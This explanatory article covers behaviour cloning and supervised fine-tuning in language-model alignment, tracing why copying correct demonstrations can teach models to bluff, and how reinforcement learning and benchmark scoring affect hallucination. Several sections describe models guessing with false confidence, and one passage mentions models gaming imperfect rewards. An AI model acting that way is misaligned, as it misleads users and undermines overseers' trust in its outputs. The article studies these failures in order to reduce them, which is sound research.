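# Behaviour cloning as an alignment method: what copying demonstrations teaches a language model

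## What is behaviour cloning, and how is it used to align language models?

Behaviour cloning is a method of training a machine to copy demonstrations of a task. A demonstrator, usually a person, performs the task while a computer records each situation and the action the demonstrator took. A learning algorithm then adjusts the machine until it takes the same actions in the same situations. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a written response, and developers usually call the method supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It is a standard step in alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers and users intend. For example, a developer who wants a model to decline dangerous requests collects demonstrations that pair such requests with refusals, then trains the model to reproduce the refusals.

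### Origins in driving and flight

Behaviour cloning is decades older than chatbots. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, described a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. He trained the first version on simulated pictures of roads, but generating 1,200 of them took about six hours of computing, and a network trained on artificial roads with only gentle curves made mistakes on sharp real ones. He therefore switched to recording a person's driving, and *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the method. The network's input was a coarse camera image, 30 by 32 pixels, and its target was the direction in which the person was steering at that moment. After about five minutes of human driving, the network could steer the van by itself, including on parts of the road that were not in the training data. Because a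 good driver stays in the middle of the road, the recordings contained no examples of returning there after a mistake. Pomerleau created these examples by shifting each image sideways and adjusting the steering direction to match.

The term "behaviour cloning" comes from research in the early 1990s on capturing the skills of human operators. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) recorded people flying a simulator and used a program to turn the logs into an autopilot. Three pilots each flew the same flight plan thirty times, producing about 90,000 recorded events. The program reduced each pilot's events to simple rules, such as pulling back on the stick if the nose is still low and the aircraft is moving. It discarded much of the pilots' inconsistency as noise, so the clones flew very smoothly, which shows that a clone can be steadier than the person it copies. But *A Framework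 for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) also identified a weakness that the method still has. The rules connected situations to actions but didn't represent the goal those actions served, such as staying in the air, so a clone could fail entirely in a situation outside the range of its examples.

### The objective

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x. Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so as to minimise the average over all demonstrations of

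−log p(y | x)

This quantity is zero when the model gives the demonstrator's response a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, each token contributes its own term. Training therefore raises the probability of each token the demonstrator wrote, given what the demonstrator had already written. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) call this procedure behavioural cloning and add that the "expert" may be a person or a stronger model.

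The same objective has a second form, which makes its meaning plainer. Suppose that demonstrators, taken together, answer prompt x with response y with probability q(y | x). The expected loss on that prompt is the sum over all responses of q(y | x) times −log p(y | x). Adding and subtracting log q(y | x) inside the sum splits it in two:

Σ q(y | x) · [−log p(y | x)] = Σ q(y | x) · [−log q(y | x)] + Σ q(y | x) · log [q(y | x) / p(y | x)]

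The first sum on the right is the entropy of the demonstrators' answers, which measures how much they vary and does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the demonstrators, which is never negative and is zero only when p and q agree on every response. Minimising the loss therefore means minimising this divergence, and the ideal clone gives each answer as often as the demonstrators do. If the model cannot match them exactly, training moves it towards the nearest distribution it can represent, which *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes as a projection of the teacher onto the model family. Statisticians call this direction of the divergence "forward" because the average is over the demonstrators' answers rather than the model's.

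The loss measures how closely a model's probabilities match the frequencies of the demonstrators' answers, and correctness affects it only through the choice of demonstrators. For example, if seven in ten demonstrators answer the prompt "Give me another word for big" with "large" and the other three write "huge", both good answers, the loss is lowest (0.61, using natural logarithms) for a model that answers "large" 70% of the time and "huge" 30%. A model that answers "large" 99% of the time and "huge" 1% is never wrong, but its loss is 1.39. A model that answers "large" 63% of the time, "huge" 27% and "tiny" 10% has a loss of only 0.72, even though it is wrong one time in ten. Giving probability to "sizeable", a good answer that no demonstrator wrote, raises the loss as much as giving the same probability to "tiny".

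The heavy penalty on the first model is typical of forward KL. Zeng and colleagues explain that minimising forward KL yields a distribution that covers everything the demonstrators do. Minimising reverse KL would let a model copy some of their habits and drop others, but computing it requires fresh responses from the model itself, which plain cloning never collects.

A model that covers every demonstrated answer is at least better than one that averages them. Liu's *Imitation Learning* describes a driving system that outputs a single steering angle and is trained with squared error. If some drivers turn left at a fork and others turn right, the angle that minimises the error is straight ahead. A language model avoids this problem because it assigns a separate probability to each possible token, so it can keep "left" and "right" as separate options.

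### Pre-training as imitation

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a base model, which developers have already trained to predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This pre-training minimises the same kind of loss. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) derive the pre-training loss from the forward KL divergence between the distribution of the training text and that of the model's own text, by the same steps as above. So pre-training is also imitation, and the demonstrators are everyone who wrote the text.

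A model that copies such a broad demonstrator can behave strangely as an assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked the base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. It produced three more requests for stories. When they asked it the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options. Their fine-tuned model wrote the story and explained the code. The researchers had picked the prompts to make a point, but both of GPT-3's continuations make some sense as predictions of text, because requests and exam questions often appear in lists.

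John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that a base model can take on many personas, each with its own way of speaking and acting. Later training targets a narrower persona, a helpful chat assistant. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but with a different demonstrator. GPT-3 had already learned French and code. A few thousand demonstrations are far too few to teach a language, but they can shift probability away from exam papers and towards answers.

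### The usual sequence of training

InstructGPT, built by Ouyang and colleagues, became the template for how developers combined these stages. For the cloning stage, OpenAI hired about forty contractors to write responses to prompts, some of which came from customers and some from the contractors themselves. GPT-3 was then trained on these demonstrations, which covered roughly 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt in a set of 33,000, and most of these responses came from the cloned model. A second network, the reward model, learned from the rankings to score responses numerically. The last stage was reinforcement learning (RL). The cloned model wrote responses to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the cloned model's weights towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original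 cloned model.

The training signal in pre-training is the next token of existing text, and in supervised fine-tuning it is the next token of a demonstration. In RL, the signal is a score for a complete response that the model wrote, and no one supplies the response it should have given.

Contractors preferred the cloned model's outputs to GPT-3's, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt, and they preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the largest cloned model about 73% of the time. Cloning had thus produced a working assistant, which RL then improved considerably. The cloned models began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, when their loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving. Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless trained them for sixteen passes, because both the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept rising. The extra passes made the models worse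 at predicting what another contractor would write, which is what cloning trains them to do, but people liked the resulting outputs more.

SFT followed by RL is still a common recipe for open-weight reasoning models in 2026, according to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), but many systems have changed how much they rely on cloning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a short SFT phase that sets the format of responses and tool calls and starts off the model's reasoning habits, after which large-scale RL develops its abilities. For *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), an agent small enough to run on a personal device, the developers inserted a stage in which the model writes its own text and a teacher model supplies target probabilities for every token. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) reports that its search agent needed a short cloning phase before it produced any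 well-formed output that could be graded in RL. Some pipelines still rely mostly on cloning. The test-time scaling survey also describes small models that learn to reason by copying a stronger model's written reasoning, from sets of about ten thousand examples to more than a million.

### Why developers clone

The main attraction of cloning is that it needs no reward function. People can demonstrate good summaries and tactful refusals without having to define what makes them good or tactful. Cloning also uses little computing power. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, compared with 60 for the version trained with RL and 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3. Training is stable because the data stay fixed and the loss is the same as in pre-training, whereas Ouyang and colleagues found that training their largest reward models could be unstable. Some safety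 researchers see another advantage, which is that a model that copies people has no score to exploit.

Behaviour cloning saves computation and engineering work, but Zeng and colleagues point out that demonstrations usually cost more to collect than preferences, since writing a good answer takes longer than choosing between two.

Cloning also conveys far more information per example than reinforcement learning (RL). Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an AI company's study of efficient fine-tuning, gives a rough argument that a demonstration supplies information in proportion to its number of tokens, while a typical RL method gets a roughly constant amount from each complete attempt, perhaps a single bit. For responses thousands of tokens long, that is about a thousandfold difference per token. This makes cloning quick but indiscriminate. The model is trained to reproduce every token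 of a demonstration, including the demonstrator's turns of phrase, mistakes and incidental facts, and the loss does not separate out what the developer cared about.

### Reproducing an answer and understanding it

Chaudhari and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning the behaviourist approach, because it copies desirable behaviour without stating the objective behind it. *What Broke & Why* says that the model learns the path the expert took but not why it was good. This is an accurate description of the training signal, but the model may still pick up the reason, because a network trained on much of the web may well find it an easy way to predict the answer. Schulman told Patel that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi. About thirty examples of the model explaining that it lacked such an ability were enough to correct this, and the correction carried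 over to many abilities the examples had not covered. The flight-simulator clones had far more data but showed no comparable generalisation. However, Schulman has also argued that copying correct answers can teach a language model to make things up.

Defining understanding only in terms of behaviour makes it easier to say what a model has learned when it reproduces the right answer, and leaves aside whether the model has any inner experience. Under this definition, a model understands what its demonstrations were for if it acts correctly in new cases and does so for the intended reason. The "reason" is whatever feature of the situation its output depends on, and an experimenter can look for it by changing one feature while holding the others fixed.

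If the assistant in a set of demonstrations tells every user who reports chest pain to call an ambulance, one model trained on them might learn to respond to signs of a heart attack, and another to the word "chest". Both models would give the same answers on the demonstrations and have the same loss. If a user writes that her jaw aches and her left arm has gone numb, the first model will tell her to call an ambulance, but the second might suggest rest. If another user writes that he pulled a chest muscle at the gym and that it hurts only when he lifts his arm, the second model might tell him to call an ambulance.

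## Why would copying correct answers teach a model to make things up?

Schulman made the argument in April 2023, in a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, called "RL and Truthfulness – Towards TruthGPT". TruthGPT was the name of an honest chatbot that Elon Musk was promising at the time. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman divided hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact, into two kinds. One is pattern completion, in which the model keeps up a confident tone when it should express doubt, goes along with a false premise in the question, or continues a mistake it made earlier. The other is guessing wrongly. He argued that the habit of guessing could come from behaviour cloning.

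### Reading facts from a graph

During pre-training, a model stores many facts in its weights. Schulman pictured them as a knowledge graph, in which points stand for things such as films and people, and links stand for facts, such as *Star Wars* being science fiction. In this picture, fine-tuning adds few facts to the graph. It mainly teaches the model a fairly small function that takes in a question, reads the graph and turns what it finds into words. A model "knows" a fact if the fact is in the graph, where a suitable function could find it.

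Suppose one demonstration pairs the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". The base model has read about *Star Wars* many times, so the graph already links the film to its genre, and training on the example teaches the function to look up an answer and state it. Another demonstration asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the labeller, the person writing the demonstrations, correctly answers "Solo". If the pre-training text never mentioned the film, the graph doesn't contain that link. Training still raises the probability of "Solo", which teaches the model to give an answer even when it doesn't know one.

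The model might learn either of two functions. Both look for a link and state the answer if they find one. If they find nothing, the candid function outputs "I don't know" and the bluffing function outputs a plausible title. Both reproduce "Sci-Fi", so the *Star Wars* example does not favour either. On the Han Solo question, the candid function gives "Solo" almost no probability and incurs a large loss. The bluffing function has a smaller loss, since "Solo" is a reasonable guess at the name of a film about Han Solo. Training on the labeller's answer therefore pushes the model towards bluffing, even though the answer is true.

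A labeller may also know less than the model. The Decoder reports Schulman's view that training on incorrect answers can cause a model to withhold information. For example, if a labeller honestly writes "I don't know" in reply to a question the model could answer, the model learns to withhold what it knows.

Labellers could avoid both faults only if they knew what was in the graph, and they usually don't. Suppose that, out of a hundred questions, the model knows the answers to 60 and the labellers know the answers to 90. If the labellers' gaps fall evenly, they write "I don't know" for 6 of the 60 questions that the model could answer and for 4 of the 40 that it couldn't. The loss is lowest for a model that matches these rates. On a hundred similar new questions, it would say "I don't know" to 6 that it could answer and make up answers to 36 that it couldn't. In practice, the labellers' gaps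 overlap more with the model's, because facts that few people know also tend to be rare in text, but nothing in the training makes the two sets of gaps match.

The thirty or so examples that stopped ChatGPT from claiming to send emails addressed an easier problem. Its developers knew that it could never send an email, so every demonstration they wrote was accurate about the model. Labellers have no comparable list of the facts that a model lacks.

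Schulman applied the same reasoning to demonstrations written by another model. In early 2023, developers were following the method used for Alpaca, training small models on the answers of larger ones. A smaller network has a smaller graph, so many of the larger model's answers contain facts that are missing from it, as "Solo" was in the example above. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to answer questions and follow instructions, but also to hallucinate more often.

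### How strong is the argument?

That same month, Goldberg (2023) restated the argument at more length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. He distinguishes three kinds of query by where the answer should come from. A text-grounded query, such as a request to summarise an article, comes with the material needed to answer it. A creative query, such as a request for a story, has no fact to get wrong. A knowledge-seeking query, such as "What are common causes of flu", requires a true answer from the model's stored knowledge. Schulman's problem arises only for this last kind. A labeller who summarises an article works from words that the model can also read, so copying the summary need not involve knowledge that only the labeller has.

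Goldberg had long been puzzled about why developers used RL when they could collect good answers for a model to copy. One common explanation is that a question has many good answers and cloning penalises all but the one in the demonstration. He found this intuitive but unconvincing, because cloning works well in practice. He was more persuaded by an argument from learning theory about negative feedback. A learner who sees only demonstrations depends on the demonstrator's choice of examples, so a careless or hostile demonstrator can leave the learner with a wrong rule by omitting the examples that would refute it. A learner who can try answers and be told whether they are right is much harder to mislead, as long as the teacher is truthful.

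If every question in a set of demonstrations is answered, the set has this kind of omission, because no example contradicts the rule "always answer". In RL, a model that follows this rule and invents a film title can receive a low score for it. Cloning also penalises the invented title, but no more than it penalises a true answer that the demonstrator did not write.

Goldberg thinks these other arguments depend on what happens in practice, whereas Schulman's "provably holds". He reasons that if a model knows the answer in a demonstration, copying it helps. If the model doesn't know the answer, it may memorise that one question and answer, which is harmless but of no use for other questions, or it may generalise and learn to make things up. Nobody knows what the model knows, so nobody can keep the harmful cases out of the data, and developers must therefore use RL.

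This is a good argument but not a proof. It assumes that a model trained on answers it didn't know will generalise towards guessing, which is a claim about how networks learn. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested that claim experimentally. The argument also assumes that fine-tuning leaves the stored facts alone, but readers of the essay objected that it usually changes the weights that hold them. One reader added that InstructGPT's cloned model made things up less often than the version trained further with RL.

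The inference from "nobody knows what the model knows" to "developers must use RL" is even weaker. Before training, a developer can ask the base model each question several times, keep the labeller's answer where the model is consistently right, and replace the rest with "I don't know". Training on the result is still behaviour cloning. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) found in *Stick to What You Know* that restricting training answers to what the base model knows can reduce hallucination. This supports Schulman's explanation of hallucination but shows that RL is not the only way to reduce it.

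A genuine proof of something close to Goldberg's claim came later. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a model can learn from nothing but true statements and still generate false ones. They compare generating statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. In the simplest case, with no prompts, their result is

error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

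The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement. The misclassification rate is the share of mistakes in labelling a mixture of half true statements and half random falsehoods, where a statement is labelled "true" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that the model might plausibly produce. For a person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the ratio |V|/|E| is small. The last term, δ, measures a form of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies. Training with the usual loss drives δ towards zero, because if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the loss.

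Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item would be new. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

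Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pre-training, and a version of the theorem covers prompts paired with correct responses, some of which may be "I don't know". Such data closely resembles a set of truthful demonstrations. The bound holds for any model, but it implies errors only when δ is small. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large. The theorem establishes that some of the guessing was present in the base model before any labeller wrote a demonstration, but it leaves open whether fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts makes the guessing worse, as Schulman argued.

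### Filling in what the demonstrator knew

Schulman's argument is a special case of a more general one that Gao published more than a year earlier in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021). A demonstrator often acts on information that isn't recorded in the demonstration. The clone is trained to reproduce the demonstrator's actions without that information.

Consider a parcel company that trains a chatbot on transcripts of its staff answering customers. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the employee looks at a screen and types "Your parcel is in Leeds". The transcript contains the question and the answer, but not the screen. Write x for the customer's message, z for the location on the screen and a for the employee's answer. A clone that has only x can do no better, by the measure of its training loss, than to give each answer with probability

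p(a | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(a | x, z)

where the sum runs over the possible locations. Here p(z | x) is the clone's prior, its estimate of how likely each location is before anyone looks, and p(a | x, z) is what an employee who saw location z would write. Drawing an answer from the left-hand side gives the same results as drawing a location at random from the prior and then answering as if it had appeared on the screen. The clone in effect rolls a die to decide what the employee saw, and then copies the employee's certainty.

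Suppose that 50% of parcels are in Leeds, 30% are in Bristol and 20% are in Hull, and that the clone has learned these proportions exactly. It will name the cities in the same proportions, regardless of where each customer's parcel is. Its answers will be right 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) and false 62% of the time. A chatbot that always answered "Leeds" would be wrong only 50% of the time.

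The training loss nevertheless favours the clone, because the clone matches the frequencies of the employees' answers. The loss also penalises admitting ignorance. If the clone moved a fifth of its probability to "I don't know", which none of the employees had any reason to type, its average loss would rise from 1.03 to 1.25. A developer can recover the 50% error rate after training by having the model always output its most probable answer, but the model will still give that answer without expressing any doubt.

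"Miscalibrated" here describes the text the customer reads, which expresses the confidence of someone looking at a screen. The clone's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since it gives "Leeds" a probability of 50% and half the parcels are there, but the customer can't see those probabilities.

The clone can also learn to ask too few questions. An employee who can see the parcel's location doesn't need to ask for a tracking number, so the transcripts contain few such requests and the clone makes few. Gao observes that a clone asks for information as often as the demonstrator did, rather than as often as it needs to. The problem can arise even if both have the same information. If the demonstrator is good at mental arithmetic and seldom uses a calculator, a clone that is worse at arithmetic will also seldom use one. A model that knows more than the demonstrator gathers information it has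 no use for and then makes a decision no better than the demonstrator's. Gao considers this less dangerous, though it could lead people to underestimate the model.

In principle, developers could fix the problem by putting everything the demonstrator knew into the prompt. But people rely on far more background than they could write down, and nothing alerts the developers when they leave something out. The clone simply guesses the missing information, which Gao regards as the worst feature of the method. He expects this to persist even in clones with superhuman abilities, because the objective still doesn't encourage calibration. He seems right about the parcel, whose location appears in no training text. It is less clear that he is right about facts like the title of *Solo*, which a larger model trained on more text is more likely to have in its graph.

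### Taking its own output as evidence

A guess does more damage when the model goes on to rely on it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses how this happens, using a game with two boxes. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who has been told where the prize is opens the correct box every time. A model learns from records of these games, which leave out what the expert was told.

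The model works perfectly as a predictor. It gives each box a 50% chance of being the one the expert opens, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random, say box 1, and again predicts a prize with certainty, although the chance is only 50%. Because the open box held the prize in every record, the model treats its own arbitrary choice as if it came from someone who knew where the prize was.

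The remedy is to distinguish what the model observes from what it does. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the outcome. A model that treats its own action as an observation updates its beliefs by

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor, P(a | θ), is the evidence that an expert's choice would carry. When the model made the choice, that evidence doesn't exist and the factor should go, leaving

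P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks the action a as an intervention, meaning that the model took it without knowing θ. The model can still learn about θ from the action's consequences, but not from having taken the action.

Ortega and colleagues show the effect over time with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows which is best, plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In two of three twenty-round runs, a model that treated its own plays as evidence settled on the wrong machine. In one of those two runs, it played machine 3 nineteen times, although the machine paid out only five times.

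The formula explains this persistence. An expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best machine as if some other machine is, so each time the model plays machine 3, it multiplies the odds in favour of that machine by six. If the machine then fails to pay, the model divides the odds by three, which leaves them twice as high as before the play. A model that treats its plays as interventions leaves out the factor of six, so each loss cuts the odds to a third. In all three runs of this version, the model came to favour the best machine.

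For a language model, the actions are the words it generates, and the hidden fact is whatever the writer of such words would have known or intended. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food restaurant's chatbot telling a customer that there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer corrects it, saying there are tacos, and the chatbot agrees, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. The chatbot rereads its own earlier sentence before each reply and treats it as evidence about the menu.

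In the parcel company's transcripts, an employee who wrote "Leeds" had seen Leeds on the screen. So once the clone has written "Leeds", it will continue as that employee would, perhaps with a delivery time from the Leeds depot. One wrong guess about the location can lead to a whole paragraph of consistent but false details. This is one way to explain Schulman's remark that models continue their earlier mistakes.

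The delusion doesn't arise when the prompt already reveals the hidden fact, because the model's own words then add nothing to the evidence and treating them as observations does no harm. Ortega and colleagues say that the effect is small when the user's text is informative and can be large when it is ambiguous. They also describe a way to train it out, in which the model acts and an expert who knows the hidden fact then shows what the right action would have been at that point. A fixed set of demonstrations can't provide these corrections, because the recorded expert never responded to the model's choices.

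### Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance

Schulman proposed using cloning to show a model how to express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit an error, and RL to teach it when to do so. Demonstrations can't teach it when, because that depends on what the model knows. RL can, because it scores answers that the model itself produced. A wrong answer gets a low score even if the labeller doesn't know why the model gave it, so no one needs to inspect the model's knowledge graph.

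The plan requires the model to have some internal indication of whether it knows an answer. Schulman thought that models do, at least for simple questions. If he was right, the model only needs training that rewards it for using that information. Goldberg argues for starting with demonstrations because RL can't reward "I don't know" if the model never outputs it. He also warns that a model might learn to say it too often, and suggests high scores for correct answers, middling scores for abstaining and strongly negative scores for errors.

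The size of the penalty sets the point at which the model should stop answering. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 4. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

This is positive only if p is greater than 0.8. A model that maximises its score will therefore answer when it is more than 80% confident and abstain otherwise. More generally, Kalai and colleagues show that a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes t the threshold. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

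With no penalty for errors, the threshold is zero. Here is how the parcel chatbot would score under each system if it still had no access to the screen:

| Behaviour | Correct answers | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses in proportion to the prior, like the clone | 38% | 0.38 | −2.10 |
| Always answers "Leeds" | 50% | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0% | 0 | 0 |

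RL with no penalty for wrong answers would raise the clone's accuracy from 38% to 50%, but the chatbot would then mislead half the customers with complete confidence. Only the penalty makes "I don't know" the best answer. Replacing cloning with RL is therefore not enough to stop a model making things up, because without the penalty RL will train it to guess more skilfully.

Gao also looked to RL for a solution, reasoning that a consistently overconfident or underconfident model will earn less reward. This is true if the reward penalises misplaced confidence. But Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that its probabilities were well calibrated before RL and noticeably less so afterwards. The parcel example suggests one way this could happen, since a model that learns to answer "Leeds" every time gives that answer a probability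 near 100% but is right only half the time. Calibrated probabilities and candid answers are separate goals, and RL can improve one while making the other worse.

RL brings a further risk, which Gao mentions. Any reward is an imperfect measure of what the developers want, and a model may find ways to score well without doing it. Developers commonly guard against this with a penalty for moving away from the cloned model, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Gao points out that this penalty discourages changes that improve calibration as much as it discourages any others. He suggests looking for a penalty that is small for corrections to calibration and large for everything else, but doesn't say how to build one.

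### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the usual way of testing models works against Schulman's remedy. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns nothing. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will score higher than an otherwise similar model that signals its uncertainty and never hallucinates.

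"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. A benchmark score doesn't change a model's weights, so these tests encourage guessing indirectly, when developers choose training methods that raise the scores. Right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing more directly when RL uses it as the reward.

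Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination would help much, since a model that did well on them would still score lower on all the others. They want the main benchmarks to state a penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. If the prompt states the threshold, a single model can do well at every threshold, and testers can check whether it abstains more as the threshold rises. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, says that the problem persists in state-of-the-art models.

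Their account is compatible with Schulman's, which concerns how a model learns to guess from demonstrations. They explain why later training often fails to remove the habit, and they reject the idea that hallucination is unavoidable. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out that some questions have no available answer, but a model can always abstain. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

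### Long answers and ranked answers

Schulman said in the Berkeley talk that questions with one short answer are the easy case. ChatGPT usually writes at length, and The Decoder reports him saying that its long answers are rarely entirely wrong but mix true and false statements. In an extreme case, the only error might be in one line of a hundred lines of code. Other answers contain nothing strictly false but still mislead. There is no obvious way to grade either kind of answer with the +1, 0 and −4 scheme. Kalai and colleagues face the same difficulty, since their theory can count any response with at least one falsehood as an error, but they accept that it would be more natural to consider how many falsehoods it contains.

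Schulman also doubted whether the reward OpenAI was using could teach a model how confident it should be before answering. Its reward model learned from labellers' rankings of answers, which record that one answer is better than another but not by how much. Labellers might always rank a correct answer above "I don't know", and "I don't know" above a wrong answer. That ranking is consistent with a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence, but it is equally consistent with a penalty of 0.25, which lowers the threshold to 20%. The reward model outputs numerical scores, but the gap between two scores reflects how consistently labellers prefer one answer to the other, which may have little to do with how much harm an error would cause.

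The labellers make mistakes, often because they lack the information to check a claim. A reward based on their approval then favours "what's convincing, what sounds right", in Schulman's words, which can include a well-written invention. He hoped that models that retrieve and cite sources would make checking easier, and that other AI models could help labellers who were struggling.

Later in 2023, Schulman returned to the subject in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, an invited talk at a machine learning conference. He described the whole method as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. The abstract for *ChatGPT and the Art of Post-Training*, Schulman and Zoph's January 2025 seminar at Stanford, still listed factual accuracy among the field's open problems.

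## Does training on facts a model does not know make it hallucinate?

The first evidence against Schulman's argument came from the InstructGPT paper, which he helped write. A reader commenting on Goldberg's essay pointed to a figure in which models trained only on demonstrations made things up less often than both the base models and the models that went on to RL. Another reader replied that the figure pools three sizes of model, and that in the breakdown by size, the cloned model beats the RL model only at the largest size, 175 billion weights, and not by much.

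The kind of hallucination the contractors counted matters more than the size of the model. Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination only on "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarising an article, where a response should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT added other information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But a contractor summarising an article has no knowledge that the model lacks, so these demonstrations don't train the model to state facts it doesn't know.

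The same paper reports scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. At the largest size, automatic graders marked 28% of GPT-3's answers as true, 52% of the cloned model's and 71% of InstructGPT's. If an answer also had to be informative, the figures were 25%, 27% and 69%. Cloning therefore reduced false answers considerably, but almost entirely by producing true, uninformative answers. When people graded the answers instead, the RL models' improvement over GPT-3 was significant but small. TruthfulQA does not test Schulman's claim, because models have read about popular misconceptions many times and testing the claim requires facts that a model has not learned.

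### Sorting facts by what the model knows

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* identifies facts a model does not know by questioning it repeatedly. The researchers generated simple questions from Wikidata, a public database, and asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, each one under ten different prompts. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and sixteen more drawn at random, which gave 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four groups.

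| Group | How the model answered | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Only some of the random answers right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
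| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The "unknown" label seems accurate. After fine-tuning on any one of these groups, or on a natural mixture of them, the model still answered at most 3.2% of unknown test questions correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, all paired with correct answers. The model learned the unknown ones much more slowly. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it could reproduce most of the known answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown examples did almost no harm, and removing them made little difference. If training continued for fifty passes, the model memorised everything and its accuracy on new questions fell. The researchers summarised the relationship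 as

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

where accuracy is a percentage, k is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned to reproduce, and u is the same share for unknown examples. On this estimate, if half the training set is unknown, memorising that half costs about four percentage points.

The damage was far greater when every training example was unknown. Accuracy on highly known questions fell from 96% when overall performance peaked to 56% after fifty passes through the training data. This goes beyond what Schulman described. A model that had learned his bluffing function would still name the founder of Science of Mind correctly, because it would retrieve the answer. Either the model had learned to answer without retrieving what it had stored, or training had damaged the stored facts.

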